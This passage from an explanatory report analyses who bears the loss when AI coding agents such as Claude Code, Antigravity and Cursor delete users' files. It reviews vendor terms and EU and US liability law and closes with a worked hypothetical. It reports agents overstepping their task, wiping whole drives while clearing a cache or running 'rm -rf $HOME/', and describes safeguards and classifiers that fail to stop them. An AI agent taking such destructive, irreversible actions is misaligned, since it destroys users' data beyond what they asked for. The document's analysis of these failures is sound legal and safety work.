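A policy can also fail without anyone noticing. According to Pik, until 28 May 2026 one badly written entry in a company's list of permitted outside tools caused Claude Code to ignore the entire list without warning the administrator. The fault didn't affect the ban on bypass mode, but it is a good reason for companies to test their restrictions.

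### Friction and false security

One reasonable reply vendors have to the demand for more safeguards is that users hate interruptions. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a user who still got prompts in Turbo mode called them "absolutely intolerable". The user was already working in a sandbox with version control, so the prompts added little protection. But the user also suggested "some sort of auto-classifier mode" as an improvement. The complaint was about constant prompts, which a fixed stop doesn't produce.

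Sandboxes block builds and tests that people need, which is a better argument against making them compulsory than against offering them. It doesn't explain why a vendor would leave Windows users without the option.

The second reply is that a safeguard can make people careless. Claude Code's fixed stop needed two repairs in less than six weeks, and someone who trusted it in early May could still have lost their home directory to `rm -rf $HOME/`. Pik points out that companies that delay updates for testing keep the old faults longer, and that a session left open for days keeps running the version it started with.

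This is a reason to describe safeguards accurately and combine them, but not much of a reason to leave them out, especially for people who have already turned the prompts off. A classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions still catches more than bypass mode, which reviews none of them.

Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command. When the company made it the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice can be consistent with its finding that people miss most dangerous commands, because checking one important change is easier than staying alert through 60 routine prompts. But the advice is for people who run live business systems, and it wouldn't have prompted Tassos to check a cache cleanup on his own computer.

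## How contracts and liability law divide the loss

If a user asks a vendor to pay for lost files, the vendor will probably point to the contract first. Google, Anthropic and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, all ask users to accept responsibility for what their agents do. These terms don't fully settle who bears the loss, because the law limits what liability a company can exclude, and those limits are about to become much stricter in Europe.

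### What users agree to

Google's additional terms for Antigravity, in a copy kept by a Linux software archive, make the user "solely responsible" for "the actions and tasks performed by an AI Agent". The user alone must also decide whether an agent suits the job, authorise its access to data, and supervise it in production environments. Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* (2025) apply almost the same clause to business customers.

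Neither clause depends on the permission setting. Someone who reads and approves every command has accepted the same responsibility as someone in Turbo mode, so Google's contract makes users responsible in more situations than the user-error defence does.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) use the word "Actions" for anything Claude does on the user's behalf, such as changing software or processing data. The user is responsible for "all Actions", acknowledges that Actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended", and agrees not to rely on them without independently confirming that they are accurate. That last requirement makes little sense for a deletion, because nobody can usefully check it afterwards and Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to avoid checking beforehand.

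These terms apply to individual subscriptions. Anthropic's commercial terms apply instead to people who use an Anthropic API key. They also apply to Antigravity users who choose an Anthropic model, at least for their use of that model.

Anysphere's *Terms of Service* come closest to the user-error defence. Under the "Auto-Code Execution" clause, a user who enables a feature that runs code without confirmation assumes all the risks, including data loss, and is solely responsible for any impact. The clause applies when the user has enabled the feature, which Anysphere promises to label clearly. A user who kept a default setting, or whose setting changed in an update, could therefore argue that they never accepted the risk.

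Anysphere could then rely on a broader clause that makes users bear all risks of using the AI's suggestions. According to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025), Cursor added that language in June 2025.

All three companies also limit how much they will pay. Each limit in the table is the greater of the two amounts.

| Vendor | Who is responsible for the agent's actions | Limit in the US | Limit for European consumers |
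|---|---|---|---|
| Google | The user, solely | $200 or 12 months' fees | No fixed limit |
| Anthropic | The user | $100 or six months' fees | €100 or six months' fees, unless the law forbids the limit |
| Anysphere | The user, solely, if they enabled automatic execution | $100 or six months' fees | The same, as far as the law permits |

Anthropic's US terms exclude damages of every kind, including direct losses. Where the law doesn't allow that exclusion, the terms cap damages at six months' fees, which is $120 for someone who pays $20 a month. The user also agrees to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their use of Actions. If an agent deleted a client's files and the client sued Anthropic, Anthropic could try to make the user cover the costs.

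Such terms are normal in the industry. *Express disclaimer*, Loyal Agents' April 2026 survey of consumer terms, found that the terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all shifted risk to the user, and that paid subscriptions made no real difference. Loyal Agents wants vendors to accept defined duties to users instead, such as a duty of care or a duty to ask for confirmation.

These contracts show who agreed to bear a loss, not who caused it. If a car park's sign says that drivers park at their own risk, that doesn't mean a driver caused the dent in their car. Accepting the terms is also weak evidence that a user understood the danger. Birhane (2026), an analysis of six AI services' terms from an EU consumer's viewpoint, notes that people often don't understand the terms they accept, and raises concerns about how those terms handle responsibility and liability.

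### What the terms cannot exclude

Google's US terms, in force since 30 July 2026, apply California law to disputes and do not limit liability for gross negligence (an extreme departure from ordinary care) or wilful misconduct. California law would restrict such limits anyway. The state's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the state's supreme court refused to enforce a release from liability for future gross negligence.

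However, companies can usually limit their liability for ordinary negligence, so the user whose C: drive Antigravity wiped would have reason to argue that Google, which already knew of Tassos's loss, was grossly negligent. Google could reply that it had offered safer settings.

Courts tend to enforce contractual limits on liability more readily between businesses because they assume companies can negotiate. But a small firm that clicks "accept" has no more real chance to negotiate than a hobbyist does.

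European consumers are better protected. Under Google's terms for the European Economic Area, they can sue in their local courts under their own country's law, and Google's liability to them has no fixed limit. For business users, Google limits its liability to the greater of €500 or 125% of a year's fees, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

Consumers also have a legal guarantee that a digital service will match its description and work properly. But the remedies may not help someone who has lost photographs. Google's (2024) terms for France list the remedies as fixing the service, reducing the price or cancelling the contract with a refund. Someone who used the product for free would get no money back. To recover the value of the files, the user would need to claim damages separately under national law.

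Anthropic's European terms keep the clause on Actions but preserve consumers' statutory rights. Anthropic accepts responsibility only for foreseeable losses, but it could hardly call lost files unforeseeable when its own documentation warns about them. The terms also exclude liability for lost business and forbid commercial use, so a freelancer who uses a personal subscription for client work is already in breach of contract when any damage occurs.

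### The new European rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024) will override many of these clauses for private users. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Because a directive binds governments, users generally can't sue a private company under it directly. In a country that misses the deadline, they may have to rely on older national law for a while.

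The new rules cover only products that reach the market after that date, so they don't apply to the losses of 2025 and 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products, but it doesn't mention software or data.

Frequent updates make the starting date hard to apply to coding agents. An update counts as a new product only if it is a "substantial modification". Unless safety law sets another test, that means a change that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee and that creates, changes or increases a danger. In 2027, a vendor could argue that its agent was still the product it had launched in 2025, and a user could answer that adding unattended overnight runs had made it a new one.

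Under the new rules, software is a product whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. The rules also cover software that a company gives away as part of its business. They exempt open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity. This exemption might cover the agent pi, depending on how Zechner supplies it.

More than one manufacturer can be liable for the same product. If Cursor ran a destructive command that a Claude model had written, the user could claim against Anysphere as maker of the whole product, and also against Anthropic if the model was a defective component. If both were liable, the user could collect the full amount from either, and the companies would then settle their shares between themselves.

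### Which lost files count

The directive covers the destruction of data and the cost of recovering it. Its preamble gives the example of "digital files deleted from a hard drive". But companies can't claim, and individuals can claim only for data they don't use professionally.

That excludes files with mixed uses. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, the European Commission proposed in 2022 to exclude only data that people used exclusively for work. The European Parliament and Council chose the narrower rule to avoid too many lawsuits. Physical property with mixed uses is covered, so if an agent somehow ruined a laptop used for both work and private life, the owner could claim for the machine but not for the work files on it.

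Even if the new rules had applied to Tassos, the photographer who lost his D: drive, he could not have claimed for any photographs he used in his work, including those he also kept for pleasure. PocketOS could not have claimed at all, because it is a company.

Users who can restore deleted files from a backup at no cost may have little to claim, because the deletion doesn't automatically count as a financial loss. Losing family photographs without a backup is mostly a sentimental loss, which the directive covers only where national law does. A user who wins the case could still receive little more than the cost of trying to recover the files.

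### When an agent is defective under EU law

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, who it was for and how people could reasonably be expected to use it, including some misuse. The preamble's example is a machine operator whose concentration lapses, much like a user who approves a fiftieth prompt without reading it.

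Turning off the prompts would often count as foreseeable use, since the vendor built a switch to do that. Anthropic recommends permission-bypass mode only for isolated environments, but the mode is so common that the company would struggle to argue that its use on ordinary computers was unforeseeable.

A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, but it does affect how much safety people can expect. Nobody should expect a mode called `--dangerously-skip-permissions` to be as safe as the default. The public may still expect an agent in any mode to clear a cache without deleting everything on the drive.

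Releasing a better product later doesn't by itself prove that an earlier one was defective. A user would therefore gain little by pointing out that a vendor later added a reviewing model. The user would have a stronger argument that the vendor could easily have blocked the deletion of a whole drive. Vendors also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence became very hard to make for drive wipes once the first cases were public.

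The user has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but some rules make this easier. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which could include session records showing whether a prompt appeared. The court must presume that the product was defective if the vendor refuses, or if there was an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user may need to show only that a defect was likely. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions and can ask for the user's logs and settings.

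The vendor can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability, so a clause making the user "solely responsible" would not block the claim. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the damage. The example in the directive's preamble is someone who negligently failed to install an update. Turning off prompts or keeping no backup could also count as fault. The directive has no formula for calculating the reduction.

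### Claims in the United States

American liability law varies by state, and a user who lost files might bring several kinds of claim. To prove negligence, the user must show that the vendor failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

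Suppose a block on deleting whole drives would cost a vendor $200,000 a year and save 20 users an average of $30,000 each. Leaving it out looks careless, because it would prevent $600,000 of losses. The same reasoning applies to users, so both sides can be negligent. If a user has a 1% chance each year of losing files worth $30,000 for any reason, the expected annual loss is $300, and a $100 backup drive is worth buying.

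To win a claim for defective design, the user must show in many states that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. California also lets a user argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Foreseeable misuse doesn't automatically defeat either argument. For a failure-to-warn claim, the user must show that the vendor gave too little warning of a danger and that a better warning would have made a difference. That would be hard for a user who typed `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and easier for one who chose "Turbo".

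It isn't settled whether these product rules apply to software. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed. The case concerned a teenager's death, so it offers little guidance on lost files.

The type of damage may be a bigger obstacle. Under the economic loss rule, people generally can't use negligence or product-liability law to recover purely financial losses when nobody was hurt and no property other than the product was damaged. They have to rely on their contract, where the limit of $100 or $200 applies again. A user would argue that deleted photographs are damaged property, and a vendor would answer that nothing was damaged because the disk still works.

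A California appeals court took a view close to the vendor's in *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003), holding that a company that lost its database, but not the equipment storing it, had not suffered a "direct physical loss". The court was interpreting an insurance policy, so another court could still treat files as property in a claim against a software maker.

Even if a user's claim succeeds, comparative fault rules may reduce the compensation by the user's own share of the blame. In California, a user who was 70% at fault can still recover 30% of the loss. Texas bars recovery if the user was more than 50% at fault, and Georgia bars it at 50% or more. In Virginia and a few other places, any negligence by the user can defeat a negligence claim.

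Scholars disagree about how much liability software makers should face. In *Crashworthy Code* (2019), the law professor Bryan Choi argued that because some software errors are inevitable, courts should ask whether the maker designed the software to limit harm when it fails. On that view, a court might excuse the maker for a model's bad command but not for failing to block the erasure of a drive.

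Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argued that for widely sold products the costs of liability may outweigh its benefits, because regulation and the fear of losing customers already push companies to make their products safer. That argument is weaker for coding agents if customers can't compare their accident rates, which vendors don't publish.

A business like PocketOS, whose founder contacted a lawyer, would first have to deal with its contracts. It could try to get around them by claiming gross negligence or computer trespass, as Delta Air Lines did when it sued the security company CrowdStrike over a faulty update that crashed Delta's computers in July 2024. In May 2025 a Georgia judge refused to dismiss those claims, which let Delta try to prove its case but didn't decide who was at fault.

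### One lost photo collection under both systems

Suppose Anna, a hobbyist, installs a new coding agent in 2027. She finds the permission prompts annoying and turns on a mode called Turbo, which the settings page describes only as faster. When she asks the agent to clear a cache, it empties the drive that holds her family photographs. She restores most of them from a month-old backup and spends 1,000 euros or dollars recovering some of the rest.

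The outcomes below are inferred from the rules, not taken from court rulings, and the percentages are invented to show how the loss might be divided. Each row changes one fact. The amounts exclude sentimental value, and the European column assumes the new rules cover the product.

| Fact changed | Anna's share of the fault | EU directive | California, if her claim survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | €900 | $900 |
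| She accepted a clear warning | 40% | €600 | $600 |
| The mode was on by default | 0% | €1,000 | $1,000 |
| She used the photographs for business | 10% | Nothing | $900, but the contract's limit is more likely to apply |
| She had no backup, so the loss was 6,000 | 50% | €3,000 | $3,000 |

In the original case, Anna would have a good claim in an EU country. An agent that erases a drive while clearing a cache has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way, and she could tell little about the danger from the name "Turbo". In California, she would first have to persuade a court that software is a product, that her photographs are property and that the contract's limit on liability doesn't apply. If the limit did apply, she might get only $100 or $200, or nothing.

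A clear warning would weaken the user's case in both California and Europe, provided it described the danger and appeared when she chose the setting. In California, it would probably defeat a failure-to-warn claim, leaving her to argue that the design was defective. In Europe, it would be evidence of her own fault, but it wouldn't excuse the vendor for leaving out an easy safeguard.

If the mode was on by default, the vendor could no longer argue that Anna had switched off the prompts. Under a contract like Anysphere's, she could also deny that she had enabled automatic execution. The vendor might still blame her for giving the agent access to the drive, so her share would be zero at best.

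If she used the photographs for business, she would have no claim under the directive, however badly the agent was designed. She might still sue under her country's contract or negligence law, but a limit such as Google's €500 for business users could apply. Business use is the only change that affects her compensation but not how much either side was to blame.

Without a backup, Anna would be more at fault but would receive more money, because her loss would be six times as large. The vendor could argue for a bigger reduction on the 5,000 that a monthly backup would have saved. If a court reduced that part by 80% and the other 1,000 by 10%, she would receive 1,900 instead of 3,000. Her home state could matter even more, because with half the fault she could recover half her loss in Texas but nothing in Georgia.
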